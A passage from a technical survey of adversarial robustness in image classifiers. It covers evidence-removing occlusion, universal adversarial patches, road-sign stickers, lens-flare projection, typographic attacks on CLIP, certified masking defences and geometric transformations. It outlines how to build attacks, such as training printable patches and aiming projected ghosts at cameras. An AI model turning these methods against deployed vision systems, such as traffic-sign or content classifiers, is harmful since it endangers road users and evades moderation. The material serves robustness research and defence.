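| ResNeXt50 | 76.2% | 0.0% | 7.88% |
| MobileNet-V2 | 68.8% | 0.0% | 5.35% |

On a 224 by 224 image, 6.57% is about the area of a 57 by 57 pixel block. An older attack that placed grey rectangles by random sampling also brought every network below 1%, but it covered 17% to 20% of the image. The learned search covers less of the image but uses many queries, about 9,600 per image.

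Yang and colleagues also attacked a network that had been adversarially trained and had extra layers to smooth out noise in its internal features. PGD with 100 steps lowered this network's accuracy only from 61.6% to 45.5%. Three rectangles of freely chosen colour lowered it to zero while covering an average of 0.48% of the image, about 240 pixels. The same attack had to cover 4% to 6% of the image to defeat ordinary networks. Because the search could choose the colours, the rectangles may have worked partly by adding evidence rather than removing it.

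The best-known results on vision transformers look far better, but they come from a weaker test. *Intriguing Properties of Vision Transformers* (Naseer, Ranasinghe and colleagues, 2021) divided each image into 196 squares and blacked out a random selection. With half the image removed, ResNet50 scored 0.1% and DeiT-S, a transformer of about the same size, scored 70%. A larger transformer, DeiT-B, still scored 37% with 90% removed. The transformers again did much better when the paper tested removing the squares that a separate model ranked as most important.

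None of these tests included a search for the squares that would most reduce this particular transformer's accuracy. The 70% is therefore only an upper bound on its accuracy against an attacker who does search, and it isn't comparable to the zeros in the table, which come from a different attack.

The architecture may not explain the gap either. *Finding Differences Between Transformers and ConvNets Using Counterfactual Simulation Testing* (2022) repeated the random test with ConvNeXt, a newer convolutional network, and Swin, a transformer. Four classic convolutional networks lost half their accuracy when about 10% of the squares were covered and nearly all of it at about 40%. ConvNeXt kept much of its accuracy even beyond 50%. It was only slightly less accurate than Swin up to that point, but much less accurate when more squares were covered.

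Removing squares from an image is also an unrealistic way to model one object standing in front of another. In *OOD-CV-v2* (2023), which tests recognition under several difficult conditions, partial occlusion reduced accuracy the most, and the choice between convolutional networks and transformers made little difference.

### Suppressing one class and promoting another

Removing evidence suits an untargeted attacker better than a targeted one. Suppose a classifier gives three classes logits of 5, 3 and 1, which the softmax converts to probabilities of 87%, 12% and 2%. If covering part of the image lowers the first logit to 2 and leaves the others unchanged, the second class wins with 67%, even though the image contains no more evidence for it than before. Lowering the first logit further cannot make the third class win, so an attacker who wants that class has to raise its logit or suppress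 the second class as well.

Covering part of a real image changes many logits at once, but the experiments fit this account. Yang and colleagues placed plain coloured rectangles on images to make ResNet50 output a chosen class, using up to 50,000 queries per image. The rectangles succeeded on 25.9% of images and covered 18% of the picture on average. Patches with textures typical of the chosen class succeeded on 99.7% and covered about 10%.

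Xu, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *Interpreting Adversarial Examples by Activation Promotion and Suppression*, measured both effects in targeted attacks that make small changes all over an image. They divided each attacked image into small regions and restored one region at a time to its original pixels. Write $d_0$ for how much the true class's logit rises when a region is restored, and $d_t$ for how much the target's logit falls. The balance between the two is

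$$r = \log_2 \frac{d_t}{d_0}$$

If $r$ is below −1, the change in that region mainly suppresses the true class, affecting it more than twice as much as the target. If $r$ is above 1, the change mainly promotes the target. If $r$ is between −1 and 1, the change does both. For example, if changing a region lowers the true class's score by 0.5 and raises the target's by 2, $r$ is 2.

Changes that suppressed the true class or promoted the target class tended to lie in the image regions the network used as evidence for the class in question. Xu and colleagues then confined an attack to the true class's region. With this restriction, the attack had to make much larger changes to get a flatworm classified as a knot, and the peak change in the most altered region rose from 0.25 to 1.2.

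The same division appears deeper in the network. Xu and colleagues used a method that matches a network's internal units to concepts people have labelled in images, such as colours, parts and objects. When an attack changed the network's prediction from table lamp to studio couch, late units that detected lamps responded less and units that detected sofas responded more. These are associations in a few illustrated cases, and the attacks are tiny perturbations, so the results do not show how a grey block affects a network's internal units.

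*AdvDrop* (Duan, 2021) removes evidence without a visible cover, by erasing details too fine for people to notice. JPEG compression breaks an image into coarse and fine patterns and rounds off the strength of each. The attack learns a rounding table that discards the details the classifier depends on. *Imperceptible Adversarial Attack via Invertible Neural Networks* (2022) points out that the resulting images resist defences that remove noise, but the attack can hardly raise the classifier's confidence in its wrong answer because it only takes information away.

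*A Unified Evaluation Framework of Physical Adversarial Robustness* (2026) separates the effect of a patch's printed design from the effect of covering part of the image. It first places a plain grey patch on each image, then counts the printed patch's successes only among images that the model still gets right with the grey patch. Suppose that out of 100 images the grey patch causes 30 failures, and the printed patch causes those 30 and 35 more. The raw success rate is 65%, and subtracting the grey failures leaves 35%. The conditional rate is 35 out of 70, or 50%, which is a fairer measure of the printed design because only 70 images were left for it to break. The framework concerns detectors that draw a box around a person, but the control works equally well for a classifier.

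### When the object is no longer there

If the mask is 1 everywhere, the new image is a plain grey square, and a classifier can't be blamed for failing to find a dog in it. The object becomes unrecognizable at some point before the mask removes everything. Errors beyond that point don't reveal weaknesses in the classifier, so a removal test needs a limit on how much the mask can remove.

Area is the easiest thing to limit. *A Bayesian Approach to OOD Robustness in Image Classification* (2024) groups its test images by whether 20–40%, 40–60% or 60–80% is covered. Yang and colleagues penalised area in the search but set no maximum for their plain rectangles. They measured how much the rectangles covered, not whether people could still name the object. The average was 6.57%, so most objects probably remained visible, but some may not have. Naseer and colleagues note that half of an image's foreground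 information may be in a tenth of its pixels. The 50 by 50 block from the worked example could completely hide a distant bird but make no difference to a close-up of the same bird.

Human studies give a better measure of how much evidence occlusion removes. *Are Deep Learning Models Robust to Partial Object Occlusion* (Kassaw and Luzi, 2024) combined a benchmark of real and artificial occlusion with a human study at several levels of occlusion. King and colleagues used the results of 165 people, who saw a striped photograph for 150 milliseconds, then an uncovered one, and judged whether the two showed the same kind of object. Accuracy was 93.0% without stripes, 87.4% with black stripes, 87.1% with stripes in the object's colour and 85.5% with stripes in the scene's colour. Only stripes in the scene's colour differed significantly from black ones, and only by 1.9 percentage points.

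These people could evidently still see most of the objects. But their scores are not directly comparable with a network's, because guessing would be right 50% of the time in this task and 0.1% of the time in a choice among 1,000 classes. A fair test would give people and the classifier the same covered images and the same list of classes, and count the classifier's errors only on images that people still classify correctly.

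Some attackers do not have to respect the limit. For example, a banned visitor in a full mask gains a lot if the camera reports no match. The remedy in that case is a rule about covered faces rather than a better classifier.

### When people lose the object and the classifier does not

A classifier can also identify an object after most of the image has been removed and people can no longer recognise it. *Overinterpretation reveals image classification model pathologies* (2020) kept only 5% of the pixels in CIFAR-10 images, about 51 out of 1,024. Convolutional networks still classified these reduced images with very high accuracy, while people recognised 19.2% of them, compared with roughly 94% of the full images.

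Borji (2026), in *A New Kind of Adversarial Example*, looked for this failure with a gradient attack that changes the whole image. It reverses the usual rules: the change must be larger than a limit $\varepsilon_l$, and the network must keep its original answer,

$$D(x, x') > \varepsilon_l \quad \text{and} \quad C(x') = y$$

where $D$ is the $L_2$ distance. At each of 60 steps the attack lowers the loss for the true class. If the image has come too close to the original, the attack pushes it back out to the required distance. At the largest setting, $\varepsilon_l = 16$, the pixel values of a CIFAR-10 image change by about 29% of their full range (as a root mean square), and the picture dissolves into coloured noise.

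Five people then classified such images, with a button for "cannot tell". As a control they also saw images with random noise of the same $L_2$ size. An independently trained network, VGG-11, classified the attacked images too:

| Smallest permitted change, $\varepsilon_l$ | 0 | 2.5 | 5 | 8 | 12 | 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network under attack (ResNet-18) | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
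| People, attacked images | 85% | 88% | 63% | 37% | 9% | 8% |
| People choosing "cannot tell" | 7% | 0% | 11% | 37% | 78% | 83% |
| People, random noise | 85% | 81% | 50% | 44% | 8% | 5% |
| VGG-11, attacked images | 93% | 96.5% | 80% | 64% | – | 48.5% |

The top row follows from how Borji selected the images, keeping only those the attacked network classified correctly both before and after the attack. The finding is in the human rows, which rest on 260 judgements in all. The 8% is one correct answer out of twelve, with a 95% confidence interval from 0% to 25%. Even 25% would leave a very large gap between people and the network. The sample is too small to show whether people find attacked images easier or harder to read than random noise.

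An adversarially trained network with 45% robust accuracy under PGD kept its original prediction on every attacked image, as the undefended network did. Detectors that look for low confidence flagged none of the CIFAR-10 images, because the network's confidence was close to 100%. A detector that measures how far an image's internal features lie from those of the training images flagged all of them, until Borji added that distance to the attack's objective. This reduced the detection rate to zero without making the attack less effective.

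An attacker has a less obvious motive for making such an image than for covering a number plate. The experiment is more relevant to how testers decide whether a picture still shows its object. Testers who cannot recruit people may use another network instead, but at $\varepsilon_l = 16$ VGG-11 still recognised nearly half of the images, while people recognised almost none. CLIP, a model trained on images paired with text, came closer to the human figure, at 24%. A tester who relied on either network would therefore count some images as recognisable when most people could no longer recognise them. On a ten-class subset of ImageNet, CLIP recognised fewer of the most heavily attacked images than of images with equally large random noise (33% against 61%), whereas on CIFAR-10 it recognised more of them.

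## Attacks that add evidence to the image

An attacker who covers part of a picture can also choose what to cover it with. In the masking formula, the attacker replaces the neutral fill $c$ with a pattern that raises another class's score, and can leave the rest of the picture unchanged. For example, a printed pattern next to a banana can make the classifier choose another class even though the banana is in full view.

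### Training a patch to work in any picture

PGD searches for changes to one particular image, and the result need not work on any other. Brown, Mané and colleagues (2017), in *Adversarial Patch*, wanted a pattern that would work wherever somebody put it. Write $A(c, x, l, t)$ for the image that results from applying a transformation $t$ (a rotation and a change of size) to the patch $c$ and pasting it into image $x$ at location $l$. The attacker looks for

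$$\hat{c} = \arg\max_{c} \; \mathbb{E}_{x,\,l,\,t}\Big[\log p_{y^*}\big(A(c, x, l, t)\big)\Big]$$

where $p_{y^*}$ is the probability that the network gives to the target class $y^*$. At each step the attacker's program draws some training images and pastes the current patch into each of them at a random place, angle and size. It then computes how the average log-probability of the target would change with each pixel of the patch, and adjusts those pixels to raise it.

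The averaging makes the patch work on images that were not used to train it. A change to the patch raises the average much more if it helps against nearly all backgrounds than if it helps against only one. Ordinary training carries over to new photographs for the same reason, but it adjusts the classifier's weights instead of the patch's pixels.

Brown and colleagues also suggest why such a pattern exists. Photographs often show several objects but have only one label, so a network has to learn which object is the most salient, and a patch can be more salient than any real object. They did not test this explanation, but they did find in a control that an ordinary picture of a toaster was far less effective than a patch trained to produce the answer "toaster".

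"Adversarial Patch" (Brown et al.) describes a patch trained against five ImageNet networks at once and tested on the same five. For a black-box test, Brown et al. trained on four networks and tested on the fifth. At each patch size, they pasted the patch at random positions into 400 random test images. They also placed a patch printed on an ordinary colour printer beside a banana on a table. The network VGG16 classified the scene as a banana with 97% confidence before the patch was added, and as a toaster with 99% confidence afterward. A version disguised as a tie-dyed peace sign kept much of its effect.

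The attacker needs full access to at least one network, but no knowledge of the scene. To work this generally, the attack must change a larger area of the image. Another group had fooled a classifier on most CIFAR-10 images by changing a single pixel, but they chose the pixel separately for each image and accepted any wrong answer.

### Stickers on road signs

An attacker who targets a road sign already knows what will be in the picture and can design the pattern for that one object. In the best-known work, Ivan Evtimov, Kevin Eykholt and colleagues made stop signs that classifiers misread, either by printing a poster that looks like a stop sign or by placing stickers on a sign. In a comparison of published attacks in *Robust Feature-Level Adversaries are Interpretability Tools*, Casper, Nadeau and colleagues (2021) credit the stickers with producing the attacker's chosen answer in the physical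 world while looking like something harmless, but not with working on arbitrary images or on other classifiers.

Gilmer and colleagues say the changes to these signs are far from subtle. They count as small only when measured by $L_0$, the number of altered pixels, with a generous limit.

Saxena, Verma and colleagues (2026) measured the effect of patches on traffic sign classification in a digital experiment, reported in *Certified Defense against Adversarial Patches on Traffic Signs via Mask-Aware Training*. They pasted a square patch covering 2.4% of the image onto each photograph from a German dataset of 43 sign classes, optimising the pattern separately for each image. The accuracy of a ResNet-50 fell from 99.2% to 76.6%. They placed the patches at random, so an attacker who also searched for the best position could probably do more damage.

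### Projected light

A projector can add a pattern without anybody touching the sign. It cannot simply shine the pattern over the object in the camera's view, because it would have to stand in front of the object to do so. Man, Li and Gerdes (2020), in *GhostImage*, got round this with lens flare. When a strong light enters a lens, a little of it bounces between the glass elements and reaches the sensor somewhere else, where it forms a faint polygon called a ghost. If the light source appears at point $A$ and the centre of the image is $O$, the ghost appears at

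$$G = O - \frac{A - O}{r}$$

where $r$ is a constant for each ghost. The ghost therefore always lies on the line through the light source and the centre. The attacker measures $r$ on a camera of the same type, then moves the projector until the ghost falls on the target. Automatic exposure helps, because the camera responds to the bright light by darkening the background, which makes the ghost stand out.

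Man and colleagues used this to make nonexistent objects appear, such as a stop sign, and to turn existing objects into others. They tested three cameras, indoors and outdoors. Success rates reached 100% at short distances but fell sharply at longer ones, because the number of projector pixels that fit inside the ghost shrinks with the square of the distance. With an $80 zoom lens fitted to the projector, they report a pattern of 32 by 32 pixels at one metre. The same equipment would produce about 3 by 3 at ten metres, which would severely limit attacks on a camera on a road.

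An attacker who knows only the camera has to project a shrunken picture of the target object. An attacker who also knows the classifier's weights can compute the most effective coarse pattern, allowing for how the lens distorts its colours, and succeeds more often. Both attackers need to keep the projector aimed at the camera.

### Written words and pasted objects

Models trained on images paired with text can be attacked with less effort. CLIP classifies a picture by comparing it with a written description of each class and choosing the closest match. Many of its training pictures, which came from the web, contain legible words related to their captions, so it learned to use writing as evidence of what a picture shows. Training a network only on labelled pictures rewards reading much less. In 2021, researchers at OpenAI, which built CLIP, stuck a handwritten label reading "iPod" on an apple,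 and CLIP classified the apple as an iPod. The attack requires a pen and a guess at the class names, but no optimisation.

Ordinary objects can work in the same way if the attacker knows which ones the classifier associates with the target. Patches optimised pixel by pixel reveal little about these associations, since they look like busy texture to a person. Casper and colleagues therefore generated patches with BigGAN, an image generator, and optimised its internal values instead of the pixels. They added terms to the loss that pushed the patch to look realistic and unlike the target class. The search needs white-box access, and the patch could cover at most a sixteenth of the image.

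A search for a patch that would make a ResNet50 mistake bees for flies produced one containing coloured circles. This prompted the researchers to paste an ordinary photograph of a traffic light into a picture of a bee. The network had classified the original picture as "bee" with 55% confidence, but it classified the altered one as "fly" with 97%. Finding the association required gradients and a generator, but anyone with a photo editor can use it afterwards.

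Photographs of the target class work surprisingly poorly as patches. When Casper and colleagues pasted them into images, the network gave the target class an average probability of only 0.0024. In the same experiment, patches from their generator also worked better than patches made pixel by pixel. However, the comparison included only patches that the network did not assign to the target class when classifying them alone, and Brown's method does not try to disguise patches in this way.

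### Changing everything except the subject

The attacker may also leave the subject alone and alter everything around it. Gilmer and colleagues tried this on the MNIST network of Mądry and colleagues, which was trained against $L_\infty$ changes of up to 0.3. They defined the foreground as every pixel within two steps, horizontally or vertically, of a bright pixel (value above 0.7). The attack could set all other pixels to any value. The digits stayed readable, but the network's accuracy was 0%.

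Their other attack on this network is even cruder. It adds a distracting line at a random angle, without aiming at any particular class, and uses no knowledge of the weights, architecture or training data. It needed a median of six queries, far below the limit of 100 that Grosse and colleagues want researchers to observe.

Gilmer's group expected the network to fail because its designers had trained it to resist only small changes. But training with a larger $\varepsilon$ would not fix the problem. The altered images are so far from the originals, by any of the usual distance measures, that a limit wide enough to include them would also include pictures of other digits. The defender would then be training the network to call a 4 a 9, for example. The attack is easy to automate on MNIST because the digits sit on a plain background. For a photograph, the attacker might have to mark the subject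 by hand.

### Proving that no patch of a given size can succeed

*PatchCleanser* (Xiang, Mahloujifar and Mittal, 2021) covers up parts of the image to provide a guarantee against adversarial patterns up to an assumed maximum size. The defender doesn't need to know the pattern or its location in advance, and the defence works with any classifier.

The defender first needs a set of blank square masks such that, wherever the patch is, at least one mask hides all of it. If the patch has sides of $b$ pixels and neighbouring masks are $s$ pixels apart, each mask needs sides of at least $b + s - 1$. In the traffic-sign experiment, the image is 32 by 32 pixels and the patch is 5 by 5, so each of the 36 masks, spaced 5 pixels apart in a grid, needs to be 9 by 9.

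The classifier labels the image once under each mask. If all the labels agree, the defence returns that label. If they disagree, the defence takes each mask that gave a minority label and adds every possible second mask in turn. If the label for one of these first masks stays the same under every second mask, the defence returns that label. Otherwise, it returns the majority label.

To certify an image, a tester checks that the classifier labels the clean version correctly under every pair of masks. With 36 masks there are 666 pairs, counting each mask paired with itself. An image that passes is safe from any patch of the assumed size, because once a mask hides the patch, the picture is the same as if the patch had never been there.

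- At least one first-round mask hides the patch and gives the correct label, so the masks can never agree on a wrong one.
- A wrong minority label fails the second round, because one of the second masks hides the patch and restores the correct label.
- If the correct label is in the minority, the mask that hides the patch keeps giving it under every second mask, so the defence returns it. If it is in the majority, no wrong label survives to replace it.

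The argument doesn't depend on what the patch looks like or what the attacker knows about the defence. The defence's certified accuracy is the share of test images that pass.

### Current certified figures

Several groups have tried to improve on this. *Revisiting Image Classifier Training for Improved Certified Robust Defense against Adversarial Patches* (2023) changes how the classifier learns to cope with masks. *PatchCURE* (2023) can apply the masks to a network's internal features as well as to the image, mainly to save computation. *PatchDEMUX* (2025), which extends the method to images with several labels, still described PatchCleanser as the state of the art for images with a single label. The more recent *CertMask* (Lyu, Lin and colleagues, 2025) uses one round of masks instead of two, and *MRCert* (Zhou, Wei and colleagues, 2026) uses up to four masks at a time.

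The table gives ImageNet results for a single patch of 32 by 32 pixels, which covers about 2% of a 224 by 224 image. The classifiers are vision transformers, but not all the same model.

| Defence | Clean accuracy | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| PatchCleanser | 83.9% | 62.1% |
| PatchCleanser with improved training, as quoted by Lyu and colleagues | 82.4% | 64.9% |
| PatchCURE, as measured by Zhou and colleagues | 81.4% | 53.4% |
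| MRCert | 81.3% | 39.5% |
| CertMask | 84.5% | 75.5% (claimed) |

CertMask's 75.5% is not a lower bound in the sense that 62.1% is, unless a further argument rules out the failure described here. Lyu and colleagues arrange the masks so that exactly $k$ of them hide any patch. If the labels of the masked copies disagree and some class appears exactly $k$ times, the defence returns that class. Otherwise it returns the majority. Their theorems prove that the masks cover the patch, but not that this rule then picks the right label. Suppose $k$ is 6, and the six copies that hide the patch are labelled correctly, as is one copy that does not hide it. If the remaining copies, say 29, all agree on a wrong class, no class appears exactly six times and the defence returns the wrong majority.

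Masks also help against patches used in actual attacks. Zhou and colleagues attacked 500 ImageNet images with 32-by-32-pixel patches. The undefended network classified none correctly, while PatchCURE classified 62.2% correctly.

PatchCURE could not certify any of the successfully patched images, because the patch itself makes the predicted labels disagree. Certified accuracy is measured on a test set of clean, labelled images, so it gives an operator no assurance about a new picture. MRCert uses additional masks to try to provide that assurance. It certified 24.8% of the patched images, in exchange for a lower certified accuracy on clean ones.

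### Where the guarantee gives out

Masking can remove real evidence along with the attacker's, so the defence works only if the classifier can still recognise the image without the hidden parts. With traffic signs, it often cannot. Saxena and colleagues found that PatchCleanser certified only 4.8% of signs with a normally trained ResNet-50 and 1.7% with a smaller network. A mask over the centre of a speed-limit sign hides the digits, so a limit of 30 looks like 50 or 80. With the smaller network, PatchCleanser certified none of the 651 speed-limit signs.

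They then trained the classifiers on signs covered by pairs of the defence's masks, with one mask in the pair chosen from near the centre half the time. Certified accuracy rose to 60.0% for the ResNet-50 and 53.5% for the smaller network. These figures come from one training run per setting and 2,000 test images, with digital patches only.

A patch larger than the defender assumed removes the guarantee. The attacker can place it where no mask hides all of it, so some of its pixels remain in every masked copy. If those pixels are enough to make all the copies agree on a wrong label, the defence returns that label in the first round. The defender can assume a larger patch from the start, but this needs larger masks, which hide more of the object. Lyu and colleagues report that PatchCleanser's certified accuracy on ImageNet is 66.4% for patches covering 1% of the image and 59.0% for 3%. The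 textured patches in Yang and colleagues' targeted attack covered about 10%.

Several patches cause a worse problem, because one mask generally cannot hide two patches in different places. Zhou and colleagues explain that the defender then needs pairs of masks to detect the attack and sets of four to recover the label. On the same base network, the certified share of ImageNet images falls from 53.4% for one 32-by-32-pixel patch to 15.6% for two. PatchCURE could not certify any images against two 48-by-48-pixel patches, each covering less than 5% of the image.

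Attackers can also violate the assumption that the patch is compact. The guarantee covers only shapes that fit inside a square of the assumed patch size, so it does not cover a thin line across the whole image, the background attack, or a ghost spread over the whole sign.

### When an attacker would add evidence

Hiding the object is usually easier than adding evidence if the attacker will accept any wrong answer and doesn't need to preserve anything in the picture. Adding evidence is worth the extra effort when the object has to stay visible or the attacker needs a particular answer.

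The first of these applies to many people who control an image file. Someone posting a compromising photograph of a victim cannot cover the victim's face without defeating the purpose, but can change the wall behind in any way. Gilmer and colleagues designed the background attack to represent this case. Pirates who add a large background to a video of a boxing match and criminals who put background patterns on phishing pages already alter backgrounds this way, without any optimisation. Most of these attackers lack access to the classifier. If a site bans an account after one prohibited upload, the account holder cannot keep querying the classifier to refine a pattern.

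To attack a classifier through a physical scene, the attacker needs something that still works after it is printed and seen from a different viewpoint. Brown and colleagues argue that this is less of an obstacle than it seems, because one skilled person can make a patch and put it online for anybody to print. People could then commit the crime without the expertise, much as Berlin feared they would with a ready-made tool. Many systems run without a person checking each input, and bystanders who notice the sticker may take it for art.

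Their results suggest some limits. They advise keeping the printed patch within 20 degrees of upright. It had some effect on a phone app they had not trained it on, but only when it filled a significant part of the picture. A patch that large is practical on an unattended table, but at a checkpoint it would draw the guards' attention to a visitor wearing it as a disguise.

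## Linear transformations of the whole image

Covers and patches alter part of a picture. Somebody who controls the image file can instead apply one simple rule to all of it, as criminals may have been doing when they blurred or stretched the logos on their phishing pages. Write the picture as a single long list of numbers $x$. A linear transformation produces the new list

$$x' = Tx + b$$

where $T$ is a table of weights with one row for each new value, and $b$ is a list of constants. (A mathematician would call the rule affine if $b$ is not zero.) For a CIFAR-10 image $T$ has 3,072 rows and 3,072 columns, or more than nine million entries, but a short rule fills them all in.

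To blur a picture, for example, a program can replace each value by the average of a 3 by 3 block around it. Each row of $T$ then has nine weights of 1/9 and is zero elsewhere. Halving the width and height by averaging gives rows with four weights of 1/4, and a quarter as many rows as before. Other rules mix the colours inside each pixel and ignore its neighbours. Here they are at work on one reddish pixel, with red, green and blue values $R$, $G$ and $B$ of 0.8, 0.3 and 0.1:

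| Manipulation | New values | The pixel (0.8, 0.3, 0.1) becomes |
|---|---|---|
| Greyscale, with commonly used weights | 0.299$R$ + 0.587$G$ + 0.114$B$ in all three places | (0.43, 0.43, 0.43) |
| Swapping red and blue | $B$, $G$, $R$ | (0.1, 0.3, 0.8) |
| Raising the brightness | Each value plus 0.1 | (0.9, 0.4, 0.2) |
| Halving the contrast | Half of each value plus 0.25 | (0.65, 0.4, 0.3) |
| Inversion, as in a photographic negative | 1 minus each value | (0.2, 0.7, 0.9) |

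The last three rows need the constant $b$.

Rotation and shift move pixels around, so it is less obvious that they belong here. A pixel at position $(u, v)$, measured from the centre of the picture, goes to

$$u' = u\cos\theta - v\sin\theta + \delta u, \qquad v' = u\sin\theta + v\cos\theta + \delta v$$

where $\theta$ is the angle and $\delta u$ and $\delta v$ are the shifts. In practice the program works backwards, asking where each new pixel came from. The answer usually lies between four old pixels, and bilinear interpolation mixes those four according to how close they are. If the point is a quarter of the way across and halfway down, the weights are 0.375, 0.125, 0.375 and 0.125. They depend on the angle and the shift but not on the colours in the picture, so once the attacker has chosen an angle and a shift, each new value is a fixed weighted sum of old ones.

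If an attacker could choose every entry in $b$ freely, they could produce any image, and every norm-bounded perturbation would count as a linear transformation. The family therefore includes only transformations that a few parameters define for the whole image.

Several everyday edits are not linear transformations. JPEG compression rounds the strength of each pattern in the image. Gamma correction raises each value to a power. A power of 2 lowers 0.5 to 0.25 but leaves 0 and 1 unchanged, which no single weight and constant can do. Brightness changes can also cause clipping, so a strong one is linear only for pixels that stay within range. For example, adding 0.3 to the pixel above would give a red value of 1.1, which the file cannot store, so the program cuts it to 1.

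### Large distances and lost information

Inversion changes the three values of the example pixel by 0.6, 0.4 and 0.8. The largest change is about 25 times the common $L_\infty$ limit of 8/255. Raising the limit to allow inversion would make no sense, because a limit of 0.5 already lets an attacker turn any picture into plain grey.

Inverting an image or swapping two of its channels loses no information, because repeating the operation restores the original exactly. Converting to greyscale does lose information. The pixel (0.8, 0.3, 0.1) and a plain grey pixel of 0.43 both become the same grey, so the original colour cannot be recovered, and the transformation's $T$ has no inverse. Greyscale therefore also belongs to feature removal, and a classifier that confuses ripe and unripe tomatoes in a grey picture may lack the information to tell them apart. Some blurs are invertible in theory, but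 they weaken fine detail so much that little of it survives when the file rounds each value to one of 256 levels.

A tester who wants to know whether a classifier fails with all the evidence still in front of it should prefer the reversible manipulations.

### Rotation and shift: a search over three numbers

PGD adjusts thousands of pixel values at once and needs the gradient to do so. A rotation with a shift has only three adjustable numbers, and an attacker can simply try many combinations. Engstrom, Tran and colleagues (2017), in *Exploring the Landscape of Spatial Robustness*, allowed rotations of up to 30 degrees and shifts of up to about a tenth of the picture in each direction. They tried 31 angles and 5 shifts along each axis, which makes 775 combinations. They compared this grid with ten random tries and with 200 steps of gradient search on the same three numbers. The table gives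 the accuracy of ordinary networks:

| Attack | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99.3% | 92.6% | 76.0% |
| One random rotation and shift | 94.2% | 60.9% | 63.4% |
| Worst of 10 random tries | 73.3% | 20.1% | 47.8% |
| 200 gradient steps | 79.8% | 62.7% | 63.1% |
| Worst of the grid | 26.0% | 2.8% | 31.4% |

On CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, 200 gradient steps lowered accuracy about as much as a single random choice of angle and shift. Engstrom and colleagues plotted the loss against angle and shift and found many small peaks, and a gradient search climbs the nearest one and stops. For norm-bounded perturbations, Mądry and colleagues had reached similar losses from different starting points. The angles that fool a network also do not form one continuous range. A network may misclassify a picture rotated by 8 degrees, classify it correctly at 12 and misclassify it again at 20.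 The grid's angles are two degrees apart, so a finer grid might find more errors, and the 31.4% accuracy is again only an upper bound.

Random guessing does well because the classifier gets some pictures wrong at many points on the grid. Most pictures had only a few combinations that caused errors, but a significant fraction had errors at a fifth or more of the grid. For a picture with errors at exactly a fifth of all combinations, ten random tries have a $1 - 0.8^{10}$, or 89%, chance of finding at least one.

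This makes the attack practical for people with little access, who need no gradients, scores or second model to carry it out. According to a survey of practitioners by Grosse and colleagues, between 24% and 29% of systems let an outsider submit 775 queries, and between 29% and 44% allow ten.

Rotating a picture also cuts off its corners, which might explain some of the errors. To check this, Engstrom and colleagues trained networks on pictures placed on a larger black canvas, so that nothing left the frame. Worst-case accuracy over the grid was still only 6.6% for CIFAR-10 and 15.4% for ImageNet.

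Training a network on randomly rotated and shifted pictures gives only limited protection. It raised the ImageNet network's worst-case accuracy on the grid from 31.4% to 32.9% and lowered its clean accuracy by ten points. On CIFAR-10 it raised worst-case accuracy from 2.8% to 58.9%, still far below the same network's 90.9% on random rotations and shifts. Engstrom and colleagues then made ten random versions of each training picture and trained on whichever gave the highest loss. This took about six times as long and brought the ImageNet network to 52.8% with no loss of clean accuracy. Also taking a vote over the network's predictions for several random versions of each input picture raised the best results to 82% on CIFAR-10 and 56% on ImageNet.

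### How newer networks cope with small shifts

Later work has concentrated on shifts of a few pixels. *Why do deep convolutional networks generalize so poorly to small image transformations?* (2018) reported that a fixed one-pixel shift, chosen without any search, fooled networks of that period about 30% of the time. The test was harder than an ordinary one-pixel shift because it also shrank each picture and embedded it in a larger one, which had not been done in training.

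Shifman and Weiss (2024), in *Lost in Translation*, used a more natural procedure. They cut a 224-pixel square out of a 256-pixel picture and then moved the cut, so that a strip of the scene left on one side and a new strip entered on the other, as happens when a camera turns slightly. They kept to pictures in which the labelled object stayed fully visible. The table shows the share of 1,000 ImageNet pictures on which no permitted shift changed the predicted class:

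| Network | Shift of 1 pixel | Shift of 9 pixels |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 86.5% | 69.8% |
| ConvNeXt-L | 94.4% | 85.7% |
| OpenCLIP, trained on two billion captioned images | 85.4% | 65.3% |
| DINOv2, trained on images without labels | 93.5% | 84.2% |

With one pixel to play with, then, an attacker could still change the answer of DINOv2 on about one picture in fifteen. These are not robust accuracies, since a changed answer may have been wrong to begin with. Size and training data alone have not solved the problem, as OpenCLIP did no better than the much older ResNet-50. (That comparison is slightly unfair: OpenCLIP classified by looking up the most similar known pictures, while the other networks had a trained final layer.)

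A network's embedding, its internal summary of an image, is even less stable. Shifman and Weiss used embeddings to find the most similar picture among 1,300 others of the same class. With DINOv2, a one-pixel shift could change the picture retrieved in 38% of cases. This instability matters to a company that builds its own classifier on somebody else's network.

Much of this sensitivity to shifts comes from the way networks shrink an image internally. Some layers keep only every second value, or summarise the image in blocks of 16 by 16 pixels. A one-pixel shift changes which values are kept or which pixels fall into each block. Detail too fine for the remaining values to represent turns into false coarse patterns, an effect called aliasing, and these patterns change with the shift.

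In *Alias-Free ViT*, Michaeli and Soudry (2025) redesigned a vision transformer to smooth away such detail before each reduction, and replaced its attention layers with ones that treat shifted images alike. They let an attacker choose the worst of 169 shifts of up to six pixels, with pixels that leave on one side re-entering on the other. The original transformer's accuracy on ImageNet fell from 82.0% to 70.9%, while the redesigned one's fell only from 81.8% to 81.3%. The redesigned transformer also did better than the other networks they tested when they moved the crop as Shifman and Weiss did, although its design does not guarantee robustness to those shifts. Training it on eight graphics processors took 487 hours, compared with 69 hours for the original.

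Shifman and Weiss propose a method that takes much less computation and needs no new training. It scores every possible crop of the picture with a fixed formula and classifies only the crop with the highest score. When the camera moves by a pixel, that crop is nearly always still in view and still scores highest, so the network receives exactly the same pixels. The formula doesn't have to find the object, and even a random one works as long as it always gives the same crop the same score. With this addition, DINOv2 gave the same answer on 98.7% of pictures under one-pixel shifts and 89.9% under nine-pixel shifts, while its accuracy fell from 84.1% to 82.7%. The method protects only against shifts, because an edit that changes the scores can also change which crop scores highest.

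Neither group tested rotation, which lowered accuracy more than shifting did in the 2017 experiments. On the CIFAR-10 grid, rotations alone reduced accuracy to 24.7%, and shifts alone reduced it to 66.2%.

### Negative images

Inverting an image into its negative has no parameters to adjust, so the attacker needs no search. In *On the Limitation of Convolutional Neural Networks in Recognizing Negative Images*, Hosseini, Xiao and colleagues (2017) trained small networks on ordinary pictures and tested them on negatives. Accuracy fell from 99.2% to 34.7% on MNIST digits, from 84.0% to 47.9% on CIFAR-10 for the deepest network, and from 98.5% to 12.7% on German traffic signs, where random guessing would score about 4%. Ten people who classified the signs with a chart of the classes beside them scored 98.5% on the ordinary signs and 97.3% on the negatives.

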